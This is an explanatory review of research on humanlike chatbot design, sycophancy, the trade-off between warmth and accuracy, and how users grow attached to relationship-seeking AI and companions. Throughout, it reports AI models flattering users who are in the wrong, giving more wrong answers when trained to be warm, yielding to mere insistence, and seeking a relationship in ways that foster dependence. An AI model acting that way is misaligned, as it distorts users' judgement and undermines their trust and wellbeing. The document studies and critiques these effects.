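A chatbot can seem human because it speaks aloud, calls itself "I", claims to have feelings, writes warmly or refers to earlier conversations. Research cited by Kirk and colleagues found that people are more likely to anthropomorphise and trust models that use speech as well as text. Memory matters too, because it gives the user a shared history with the assistant.

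In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) wanted to find out which cues users notice for themselves. They had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. Almost 68% then rated it somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it as conscious to some degree.

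People gave quite different answers when the researchers asked them to explain in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not. About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% whether it understood their perspective, and 23% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, and equally few mentioned warmth. The 75% figure may therefore reflect how people answer a direct question more than what they were thinking while they chatted.

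People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil found the chatbot more humanlike (an average of 3.98 on a five-point scale) than people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea did (3.29). Men and women gave similar ratings, as did heavy and light users of AI.

### Does a more human chatbot earn more trust?

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues then tested the effect on trust with 2,400 new participants in six countries. Each participant talked to a chatbot with both, one or neither of two sets of features. With the first set, the chatbot had a human name and icon, used emojis and informal language, and varied the speed and length of its replies. With the second, it showed empathy, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style.

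The chatbot with both sets seemed more humanlike than the one with neither, by 0.39 points on the five-point scale, but not more competent or intelligent. Participants also played a trust game for real rewards, in which they chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. They entrusted almost the same number to the most and least humanlike versions (a standardised difference of 0.002). The experiment was large enough to rule out anything beyond a small effect. Participants wrote more to the most humanlike version, though it also wrote more to them.

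These averages combine countries with somewhat different results. In Brazil, human-like features raised the trust people reported in AI. In Japan, the version with a human name and informal style but without the added empathy lowered it. These results are suggestive at best, because each version had only about 100 users per country and the analysis was exploratory. Still, it is risky to assume that a design that raises trust in one country will raise it in another.

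The researchers suggest that human-likeness left trust unchanged because it did not alter what people thought of the chatbot's abilities or whether it shared their goals. This fits the account of Mayer and colleagues, in which trust rests on ability, benevolence and integrity. The researchers did this work at Google, which might welcome the finding that human-like design is less risky than critics feared. They limit the finding to short text conversations about harmless subjects. People who ask a chatbot about a lump or a divorce might well react differently. The researchers also barred the chatbot from deceiving people, for example by claiming to have emotions, so the experiments can't show how such claims affect trust.

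### What flattery does to judgement and trust

The fullest study of how flattery affects users is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), which adds an experiment to the 2025 preprint of the same title. The researchers studied what they call social sycophancy, which means affirming users' actions and self-image as well as their claims.

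The researchers first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that, on average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. In 2,000 disputes where members of a Reddit forum had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models sided with the user 51% of the time. In one case, reported by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top human reply said visitors were meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

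Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which the forum had blamed the person asking, then read a reply that either affirmed their actions or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite.

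The table gives the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply compared with a critical one, in points on 1-to-7 scales (0 to 7 for trust).

| | Imagined dispute, tone also varied | Imagined dispute, source also varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
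| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Willingness to repair covered apologising, doing something to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. In the live chat, this willingness was about 10% lower after talking to the sycophantic model. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. One reason may be that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

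In the imagined disputes, participants put more trust in the reply that was wrong according to the forum's consensus. The live chat is harder to interpret because nobody knew who had been at fault, and some participants may have been right to think they had nothing to apologise for. The comparison model was also instructed to disapprove, so it was no more independent than the flattering one. The experiments had no neutral reply, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. They therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from flattery raising people's confidence and how much from criticism lowering it.

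Even so, a single conversation was enough to produce these effects, and controlling for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI hardly changed them. Participants often called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair", and according to the preprint, they mentioned objectivity about as often after talking to it as after talking to the critical model. Many users apparently can't tell from a conversation whether the model has given them an independent opinion.

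### Saying you trust a chatbot and being swayed by it

Surveys usually ask people how much they trust AI, but their answers may be a poor measure of how much AI influences them. In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Both groups got the same replies, all written by an AI. Participants trusted the supposed person more, by 0.56 points for ability and 1.09 for morals. But the label did not significantly affect how much the reply changed their view of the dispute or their willingness to make amends.

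The first experiment varied tone similarly, with some replies written in a neutral style and others as if by a close friend. Tone had no significant effect on participants' judgements either.

| What varied | Stated trust | What people did or decided |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like design (Schimmelpfennig and colleagues) | No overall change, but differences between countries | Entrusted the same number of points and wrote more |
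| Friendly tone (Cheng and colleagues) | A modest effect on moral trust only | No significant change in judgement |
| "Human" label in place of "AI" (Cheng and colleagues) | Higher | No significant change in judgement |
| Agreement with the user (Cheng and colleagues) | Higher | Surer they were right and less willing to repair |

Of these changes, only agreement with the user clearly affected both trust and judgement. This weakens the case for relying on a label saying "this is an AI" to protect users. The payroll clerk could say in a survey that she doesn't much trust chatbots and still become more certain of her view of her manager after each conversation.

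### What happens when developers make a model warmer

A friendly tone made little difference in that experiment because the researchers kept the replies' content fixed. In practice, training a model to sound warmer can also change what it tells people. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

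*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, a 2025 preprint, describes an experiment in which GPT-4o rewrote ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to preserve every fact, validate the user's feelings and write as if to a trusted friend. They then trained language models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about medicine, trivia, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

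The original models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 35% of questions, depending on the task. Training for warmth raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was larger when the user sounded sad or stated a false belief.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors in the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
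| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but 7.4 is the better figure for an ordinary question. In an example of such an error from a 2026 summary on the Oxford Internet Institute's website, most models confirm that coughing to stop a heart attack is a hoax, but a warmer model might call it an "interesting response".

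To check whether extra training alone damages a model, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, terse style. These models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also kept most of their general knowledge and mathematical ability, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on a test of general knowledge. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

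### Whether newer models and methods avoid the trade-off

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth caused the drop in accuracy. They trained three small models on a larger set of similar conversations, and included a version trained on the original replies, which had not been made warmer or colder. This version often did as badly as the warm one. Llama's accuracy on common falsehoods fell from 74% to 65% with either kind of reply. A DeepSeek model's score on school mathematics fell from 82% to 55% with the original replies and to 59% with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the damage came from training on chatty conversations that had little in common with the tests.

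Model size may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. Shi and colleagues used only small models, and the model that lost general knowledge in the earlier study was also small. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold comparison on larger models. It seems possible that almost any careless retraining harms small models, while in larger ones the warm style itself causes more of the harm.

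Shi and colleagues also tried a better method. They built training examples that resembled the tests and varied the tone by subject, so that the model would be direct about mathematics, firm with mistaken users and warm with distressed ones. This avoided much of the loss in accuracy. But when they used the same examples with a warm tone throughout, all three models became less honest under pressure. Llama's honesty score fell from 50% to 27%, but only to 42% when the tone varied. A preliminary attempt to reward empathy directly also weakened factual recall and honesty, though the researchers tried this only once, on one model.

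Warmth and sycophancy may also be hard to separate inside a model. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, adjusted the internal activity of Llama 2 7B, a small 2023 model far weaker than current ones, along directions associated with each trait. Pushing sycophancy down from 85.0 to 46.0 also lowered warmth from 61.5 to 26.5. When the researchers corrected for the overlap between the two directions and pushed warmth up at the same time, they achieved a partial separation, with warmth recovering to about 43 and sycophancy at 51.5.

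The best evidence on recent models comes from Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*. They tested eight assistants, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations where a simulated user pressed for a particular answer over five messages. An automated judge scored sycophancy separately from coldness, which includes ignoring or distorting what the user has shared. An assistant could therefore sympathise with a user without being scored as sycophantic.

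With ordinary instructions, the assistants were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the relevant scenarios. The researchers designed the scenarios to be difficult, so these rates don't describe everyday use. They then tried instructions that put accuracy first, and others that asked for both accuracy and warmth.

| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash, cold | GPT-6 Astra, sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra, cold |
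|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The combined instructions cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in all four models that received them, without making the models colder. Accuracy-first instructions reduced sycophancy further. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the combined instructions to their own scoring rules, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere. Still, it seems developers can avoid much of the trade-off between warmth and accuracy by asking for both. Developers who ask only for warmth, as some makers of companion apps may, probably won't avoid it.

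### The case for a warm assistant

People may not tell a cold assistant what it needs to know, and may not listen when it corrects them. This is one reason not to make assistants as neutral as possible, even if warmth can make them less accurate. Pulipaka and colleagues give the example of a man who believes the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for saying so. If an assistant ignores the humiliation and lectures him on physics, he may not stay to listen, even though its facts are right. A good assistant would tell him that the earth is round and be kind about what happened to him.

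The evidence for these benefits is weaker than the argument for them. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment, people wrote more to the human-like chatbot. They might also disclose more to it, but these conversations were mostly about topics like food. In the project's first study, 76% of participants said they would prefer a more human-like AI, which shows that people want warmth but not that it helps them learn.

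Cheng and colleagues' first experiment tested more directly whether warmth helps people accept criticism. Some participants read a critical reply in a friend's voice and others read one in a neutral voice, and both groups were about equally willing to make amends. A friendly tone did narrow the gap in moral trust between flattering and critical replies, and in the preprint's analysis it raised moral trust by about 0.4 points. This hints that people may think better of a critic who sounds kind, even if they are no more willing to make amends. That could matter over months, because a user who thinks well of a critical assistant may keep consulting it, but none of these experiments followed people for long enough to find out.

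When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions, honesty scores rose in all six model versions they tested, but accuracy on medical reasoning fell in five. The untrained Llama model's accuracy dropped from 43% to 29%, and it sometimes referred people to crisis services when they had asked a medical question. A distressed user needs an assistant that can respond to the distress and still answer the question.

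### When a cue is a good reason for trust

A cue can help to make trust warranted only if it is more common when the assistant is reliable than when it isn't. For the cue of agreement, the rule for updating a belief is

odds(right | agreement) = odds(right) × P(agreement | right) / P(agreement | wrong).

Suppose the clerk has quarrelled with her manager and thinks it equally likely that she was in the right or in the wrong. The assistant tells her she did nothing wrong. Assume it says this to 90% of people who are in the right and to 51% of those who are in the wrong, which was the average for the models in Cheng and colleagues' forum test. The odds that she was right become 0.90 / 0.51, or about 1.8 to 1, so she should be 64% sure. If the assistant sided with only 10% of people who were in the wrong, she should be 90% sure after the same reassurance, but she can't tell from the reassurance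 which kind of assistant she has.

If an assistant is equally warm whether its answers are right or wrong, its warmth is no evidence that they are right. If one of two otherwise similar models had been made warmer by the training that Ibrahim and colleagues studied, it would deserve slightly less trust on questions of fact. A quick reply or a human name isn't evidence of accuracy either. An assistant's memory is a little more informative, but only about mistakes the user has already corrected.

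How an assistant responds to disagreement may be a better cue. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, every assistant changed its view when the user gave good new evidence, but with ordinary instructions the assistants also gave way to mere insistence in about a third of the sycophancy scenarios. If the clerk's assistant changes its mind after she has only repeated herself, she has reason to trust its agreement less. She could also start a new chat and describe the quarrel as if she were the manager. If the assistant sides with the manager just as readily, she shouldn't give much weight to its earlier support for her.

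## How attachment grows with repeated use

Most experiments on human-likeness and flattery measure how people react in a single sitting, but the payroll clerk has talked to her assistant for a year. Over that time she might tire of its sympathy, begin to miss it on evenings when she doesn't open the app, or both at once.

The best evidence on how attachment grows with repeated use comes from two trials that Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran in 2025 for the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In one, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people talked to it once and, about a month later, answered more questions.

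### Setting how strongly an AI seeks a relationship

The researchers wanted to vary relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning the ways an AI invites a bond, such as claiming feelings, talking about itself or seeming personally invested in the user. A developer can produce this behaviour by instructing a model to act like a friend, but users can undo such instructions. When the researchers asked models in simulated conversations to behave more like a tool, those that relied on written instructions dropped about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, which erased the difference the trial was meant to study.

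The researchers used a steering vector instead. As a language model processes a conversation, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers and passes them to the next layer. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add at one layer:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's own list, v is the steering vector, and λ (lambda) sets the strength and direction of the change. To find v, the researchers had language models write thousands of pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair seeking a relationship and the other avoiding it. They then adjusted v until adding it made the first kind of answer more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely.

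The trials used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, at five steering settings. At −1 and −0.5 the model avoided a relationship, at 0 it was unchanged, and at 0.5 and 1 it sought one. In the simulated conversations, requests for a different style moved a strongly steered model by less than a quarter of a point. Such requests swayed the unsteered model as easily as the instructed ones, so the main comparisons were between the two positive settings and the two negative ones.

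Increasing the model's relationship-seeking also raised its score on sycophancy tests, from 36.9% to 88.6% across a slightly wider range of settings than the trials used. Ibrahim and colleagues saw a similar side effect when they trained models to be warm. Participants who got a friendlier AI therefore probably got a more flattering one too, and the trials can't separate the effects of friendliness and flattery.

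### What participants did

Each conversation in the month-long trial lasted five to ten minutes. The researchers randomly assigned some people to discuss their emotional and personal lives, choosing from 25 topics such as health, careers and relationships. The others debated British policy with an AI that argued in favour of each proposal.

They also randomised whether the AI could remember earlier conversations. In one group, GPT-4o summarised each conversation, including the person's preferences and feelings and any advice from the AI. The AI received these summaries the next day with instructions to use them. In the other group, the AI had no information from earlier conversations. After each conversation, participants rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the AI was on scales from 0 to 100. On Fridays they also answered questions about how attached they felt.

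### Liking fell while wanting rose

Research on addiction distinguishes liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually occur together, but they can diverge with repeated exposure. For example, a gambler may feel a strong urge to play a machine that has become boring.

The daily ratings measured liking. The main measure of wanting was separation distress, which is sadness or anxiety when contact with an attachment figure ends. Participants rated how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

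At first, people found the relationship-seeking models about 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. Over the month this gap shrank to about 4 points, partly because people grew to like the relationship-avoiding models more. Separation distress grew with continued exposure to relationship-seeking AI, but people's sense that the AI understood them and that they had a connection with it fell in every group, by an average of 1.7 points a week, and faster with relationship-seeking models. This differs from human friendships, where people usually expect to miss someone more because they feel closer to them.

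The topic of conversation also mattered. People who discussed their emotional lives scored 8.6 points higher on reliance, which combined acting on the AI's advice with wishing they could consult it between sessions. The gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. They also felt more comfortable sharing personal thoughts, and that gap grew from 4.2 points to 9.3. Some difference in reliance is unsurprising, since a debate about the health service gives people little advice to act on, but that doesn't explain why the gaps widened. Separation distress was only 1.9 points higher with emotional topics, a difference that could be due to chance.

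These questions cover only some of what psychologists mean by attachment. According to a Harvard summary of work by Julian De Freitas, attachment relationships tend to have four markers. People want to stay close to the attachment figure, feel distress when it is unavailable, turn to it for comfort under stress, and feel secure enough because of it to explore the world. The trial measured distress directly, and the question about wishing to consult the AI relates to closeness and comfort. The trial did not measure whether the AI made people feel secure enough to go out and do other things, which is probably the healthiest of the four markers.

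### Saying goodbye and wanting more

People's reports of their feelings can be unreliable, so the researchers also observed their behavior. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a last conversation with their AI, which would take extra time for no extra pay. About 44% chose to say goodbye, and their separation distress averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who left.

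In the trial with a single session, 28% of people said goodbye to the chatbot, compared with 44% in the trial with repeated sessions. Some of these goodbyes are ordinary politeness, since people also say "please" to chatbots. The difference is consistent with growing attachment, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the trials, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Overall, people did not say goodbye significantly more often to the relationship-seeking models than to the relationship-avoiding ones, because many also said goodbye to the most aloof model. The researchers suspect that people were curious about how it would respond. Of those who said goodbye to it, 15.8% felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

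A month with a relationship-seeking AI also raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future by 5.8 points, and a month of emotional conversations raised it by 7.4. A single session had no detectable effect on that likelihood a month later. People with more separation distress were also more likely to want AI companionship in future. The researchers worry about a cycle in which using a companion creates demand for more companions. This is plausible, but the trial measured intentions, which people often don't act on.

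### Why moderate relationship-seeking had the strongest effect

Engagement, attachment, the sense that the AI was a friend and the demand for future companionship all peaked when the model's relationship-seeking was set to a moderate 0.5. At full strength, people liked the model less and showed fewer signs of attachment.

The researchers compare this with the uncanny valley. An AI that shows intense emotion or claims to have lived through things may remind people that it is a machine and make them suspicious of it. People are less resistant to an AI that asks how an interview went and seems pleased with the answer.

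This is somewhat reassuring about the most extreme companions, at least for the general public, but less so about ordinary assistants. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Relationship-seeking rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale, and the newer models clustered around the equivalent of 0.3 on the dial, near the setting with the strongest effects. Models released since then may be more or less relationship-seeking.

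The timing of these effects also matters for training, because companies often train assistants on people's choices between answers in a single conversation, when relationship-seeking is most appealing. A developer who asked the same people again after a month would see a much smaller preference for it. The plainer models that people grew to like might therefore be better products in the long run, but the researchers note that their participants had a financial reason to keep coming back. Ordinary users might leave a plain assistant before they came to like it.

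### Mood and mental health

Attachment would be less worrying if it came with benefits, as it does in a good friendship. People were 2.9 points more positive after a conversation with relationship-seeking AI than after one with relationship-avoiding AI, but this small benefit shrank slightly with each session.

Relationship-seeking did not lead to better mental health over the month. The researchers combined answers to standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, well-being and social connection into scores for emotional and social health. Relationship-seeking changed emotional health by −0.02 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from one another) and social health by +0.05. Neither result was distinguishable from zero, and the margins of error make an average effect much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation unlikely in either direction. Memory had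 no detectable effect on either score.

People who talked about their feelings and problems for a month ended with slightly lower emotional health than people who debated policy, a difference of 0.09 standard deviations. This doesn't necessarily mean that the emotional conversations did harm, because compared with people who had talked to the AI only once, the emotional group was no worse off and the political group was 0.16 standard deviations better off. The researchers therefore describe the difference as a missed benefit. However, the comparison with people who talked to the AI once is between two trials, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison between topics, which were randomly assigned within one trial.

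It isn't obvious why arguing about policy would improve emotional health. Perhaps a short daily debate is stimulating, while a daily conversation about a bad manager keeps the user thinking about the manager. The trial didn't test this explanation.

The researchers suggest that any harm may come from time with an AI crowding out healthier activities. Ten minutes a day is unlikely to crowd out much. In a trial with heavier everyday use, ChatGPT users who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*).

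### One person in four

Averages can hide people whose liking and wanting diverged much more, or not at all. The researchers estimated whether each participant's liking and separation distress rose or fell over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.4% | 19.1% |

The researchers describe the 23.4% of participants whose liking fell while their wanting rose as showing signals of dependency formation, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. They counted only the direction of each trend, so the group includes people whose liking ratings fell slightly while their Friday sadness rose slightly. Liking fell for 42.5% of all participants and wanting rose for 68.2%. If the two were unrelated, about 29% of people (0.425 × 0.682) would show the pattern by chance. The actual share was lower because liking and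 wanting usually moved together.

The comparison between models is more informative, because chance patterns should be equally common in each group. The odds of showing the profile were 1.32 times as high with relationship-seeking AI as with relationship-avoiding AI. The researchers converted this into a number needed to harm, which is how many people must face a risk for one more of them to be affected:

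number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

The conversion requires a baseline rate. The 23.4% rate covers everyone, so the rate among people with relationship-avoiding models was probably a little lower. If it was 21%, the odds were 0.21 / 0.79, or 0.266. Multiplying by 1.32 gives odds of 0.351, which is a risk of 0.351 / 1.351, or 26%. That is 5 percentage points above the baseline, and 1 / 0.05 is 20, the figure the researchers report. Using 23.4% as the baseline gives about 19.

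Of 20 people using a relationship-seeking AI, about five would show the profile, and about four of those five would also have shown it with a relationship-avoiding AI. For people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking AI, the odds ratio was 1.63 and the number needed to harm was 12, which implies that the share showing the profile rose from about 18% to 26%. The comparison group debated policy with a relationship-avoiding AI, which few people who want a companion would choose instead.

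For emotional topics alone, the number was 28. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look only for an effect in the predicted direction, and this result would not have been significant in a two-sided test. The evidence is stronger for the effects of relationship-seeking, alone or combined with emotional topics.

Some people became more attached whatever the AI was like. Compared with people who had rarely or never used AI, heavy users scored about 11 points higher on both reliance and separation distress, and almost 20 points higher on demand for future companionship. Heavy use may make people more prone to attachment, or people who attach easily may become heavy users. Religious participants also reported more attachment than secular ones. People with poorer social health found the AI slightly less engaging but wanted more AI companionship in future. There was no reliable sign that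 any group was especially sensitive to the combination of relationship-seeking and emotional topics.

### What memory added

Memory had little effect on most outcomes in the trial, although Kirk and colleagues' earlier essay on socioaffective alignment had expected personalisation to deepen people's relationships with AI. The trial was a fair test of this idea because participants clearly noticed the memory. The score for whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations was 83.6% with memory and 33.0% without.

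| Outcome | Effect of relationship-seeking | Effect of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as more of a friend than a tool | +14.5 points | +3.0 points |
| Feeling that AI seems conscious | +11.0 points | +4.5 points |
| Emotional and social health | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

Memory improved some signs of a good relationship over time. But the trial was large enough to detect a three-point change in whether people saw the AI as a friend, so it would probably have detected a large effect on attachment too, if there had been one.

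Relationship-seeking models also seemed more personalised than relationship-avoiding ones, by 8.9 points, even when they had no memory. An AI that writes "that sounds like you" can seem to know a person it knows nothing about. The assistant's manner may be part of why the clerk feels that it knows her, so that feeling is weak evidence that its notes are accurate.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) reached a similar result in *Tailored to you*. They had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had summaries of earlier sessions for one group, a summary of a long questionnaire the person had filled in for another, and neither for the third. Participants rated both personalised chatbots as much more personal than the one with neither. Closeness grew at about the same rate in all three groups, and average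 closeness was almost identical, at 4.18 with memory, 4.22 with the questionnaire and 4.16 with neither.

Memory may still change what people do without changing how close they feel. In the same trial, people's rate of revealing personal details grew faster when their chatbot had memory, although they did not report opening up more. In a final task, they accepted somewhat more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions, but no more of its impossible ones. Both findings come from exploratory analyses that did not correct for the number of tests, so they need to be replicated.

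These results weaken the idea that memory by itself makes people attached. They don't rule out an effect of being known, because a summary of short chats captures little about a person. After a year, an assistant could connect the clerk's latest quarrel with one from last spring. No trial has yet tested memory over such a long period.

How well a companion remembers may matter more than whether it remembers at all. In *PAIR* (2026), a small study of an AI companion, participants valued it when the companion connected past events to new ones. One was pleased when it recognised a new habit of going to a café after work as "a very good change". Twelve said it forgot things, and one had to repeat everything despite having talked to it earlier the same day. Nine said their corrections did not last or that they had stopped making them.

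Users also get to know the assistant. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) reports a 14-day trial of the same companion in which people wrote less each day but rated its help slightly higher, with an average of 4.94 in the first week and 5.14 in the second. They may have learned what to tell it. Someone who has learned how to get good answers from an assistant could easily feel that it has come to know them.

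### From a paid trial to everyday use

The month-long trial used Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model far weaker than today's assistants. A better model might stay interesting for longer, which would slow the fall in liking, or users might become more attached to it. The trial doesn't show which would happen. It also used short text conversations at set times, whereas the clerk can open her app at midnight after a bad day and talk for an hour.

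Payment gave people who had grown bored a reason to return, so their falling ratings stayed in the data. In ordinary life, they might have deleted the app. The trial therefore can't show whether wanting an AI more leads people to use it more. Some of the sadness on Fridays may also have been about the study itself, which 93% of participants said they enjoyed. This makes any one person's trend harder to interpret, but it matters less for the comparison between models, since everyone was in the same study.

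The participants were a cross-section of British adults, and few had used AI for companionship every day before the trial. The results may understate what happens to people who seek out a companion because they are desperate for one, and overstate it for people who use an assistant mainly for spreadsheets.

A month of rising sadness and falling enjoyment is not enough for a diagnosis either. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The review concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with them, but that the evidence does not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. A participant in the 23.4% might have felt a little sadder each Friday and enjoyed the AI a little less, but still slept well, gone to work and seen friends as usual.

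## What months of companion use do to loneliness and social life

Loneliness is the unpleasant feeling of having less social connection than one wants. It isn't the same as being alone, so a companion could leave the payroll clerk feeling less lonely while she sees fewer people. Researchers therefore need to measure both loneliness and time spent with others.

The findings depend on how long the study lasts. People tend to feel less lonely just after a conversation with a companion. Trials lasting a few weeks have mostly found no change on average. In studies lasting a year, people who use companions more are slightly worse off, but this may be because unhappy people use them more.

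### Relief after a conversation

The best evidence of benefit comes from a series of experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In one, people who do small paid tasks online spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. The researchers told a fifth group, who also talked to the chatbot, that it was a human, and analysed only those who believed it. Everyone rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after. The effect size *d* is the change in standard deviations, with positive values meaning less loneliness. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

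| How people spent 15 minutes | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 0.30 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | −0.15 |

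The chatbot did about as well as a human, though the human was a stranger the participant would probably never meet again. The groups were small because the researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits, mostly for misreading one confusing question. The results held when the researchers included them.

In a second, week-long experiment, one group spent 15 minutes a day talking to a chatbot with a memory, while a comparison group only reported how lonely they felt. Average loneliness in the chatbot group fell from 36.6 before a conversation to 30.7 after it. The scores after conversations were about 5.5 points lower than the comparison group's.

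This shows that the relief can recur each day, but not that it builds up. Loneliness fell over the week in both groups, perhaps because the daily questions felt like someone checking in, and the gap between them did not grow. The comparison also uses loneliness scores from just after a conversation, when any benefit should be greatest. Testing for a lasting benefit would require measuring loneliness the next day, before the person opened the app again.

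In a study of 1,381 people, De Freitas and colleagues then tested which kind of chatbot reduces loneliness. A caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points. A formal assistant built on the same model, which gave help without emotional responses, lowered it by 2.1, and a chatbot that could only do tasks such as arithmetic and unit conversion made no significant difference. Feeling heard explained more of the companion's advantage than its conversational skill did. People rated the companion 70.6 out of 100 for making them feel heard and the assistant 24.9.

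Participants in these experiments could easily guess that the researchers were studying loneliness, which may have influenced their answers. A final experiment reduced this problem by asking about loneliness only after the conversation, and it still supported the main result. So a kind chatbot can probably ease loneliness for a while.

### Trials lasting two or three weeks

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The games were a good comparison because they also involved typing alone on a device. Replika made no significant difference to loneliness or to social health, which included measures such as feeling part of a community.

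After one and two weeks, the Replika group had a stronger desire for company, support or someone to talk to than the word-game group (about 1.9 versus 1.5 on a five-point scale). The difference had disappeared by the end of the trial. Talking to a chatbot may have reminded people of what they were missing. That would be useful if it led them to call a friend, but the trial found no change in their relationships.

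This trial could easily have missed a small benefit. The smallest difference that a simple comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

*d* ≈ 2.8 × √(2 / *n*),

where *n* is the number of people in each group. About 78 people per group finished the trial, which gives 0.45. The effects in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments were mostly between 0.2 and 0.3, so the trial rules out a large lasting benefit better than a modest one.

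*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) reports another trial, with 296 students in their first semester at university. For two weeks, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student each day, some texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Texting Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing the journal did. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), and their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

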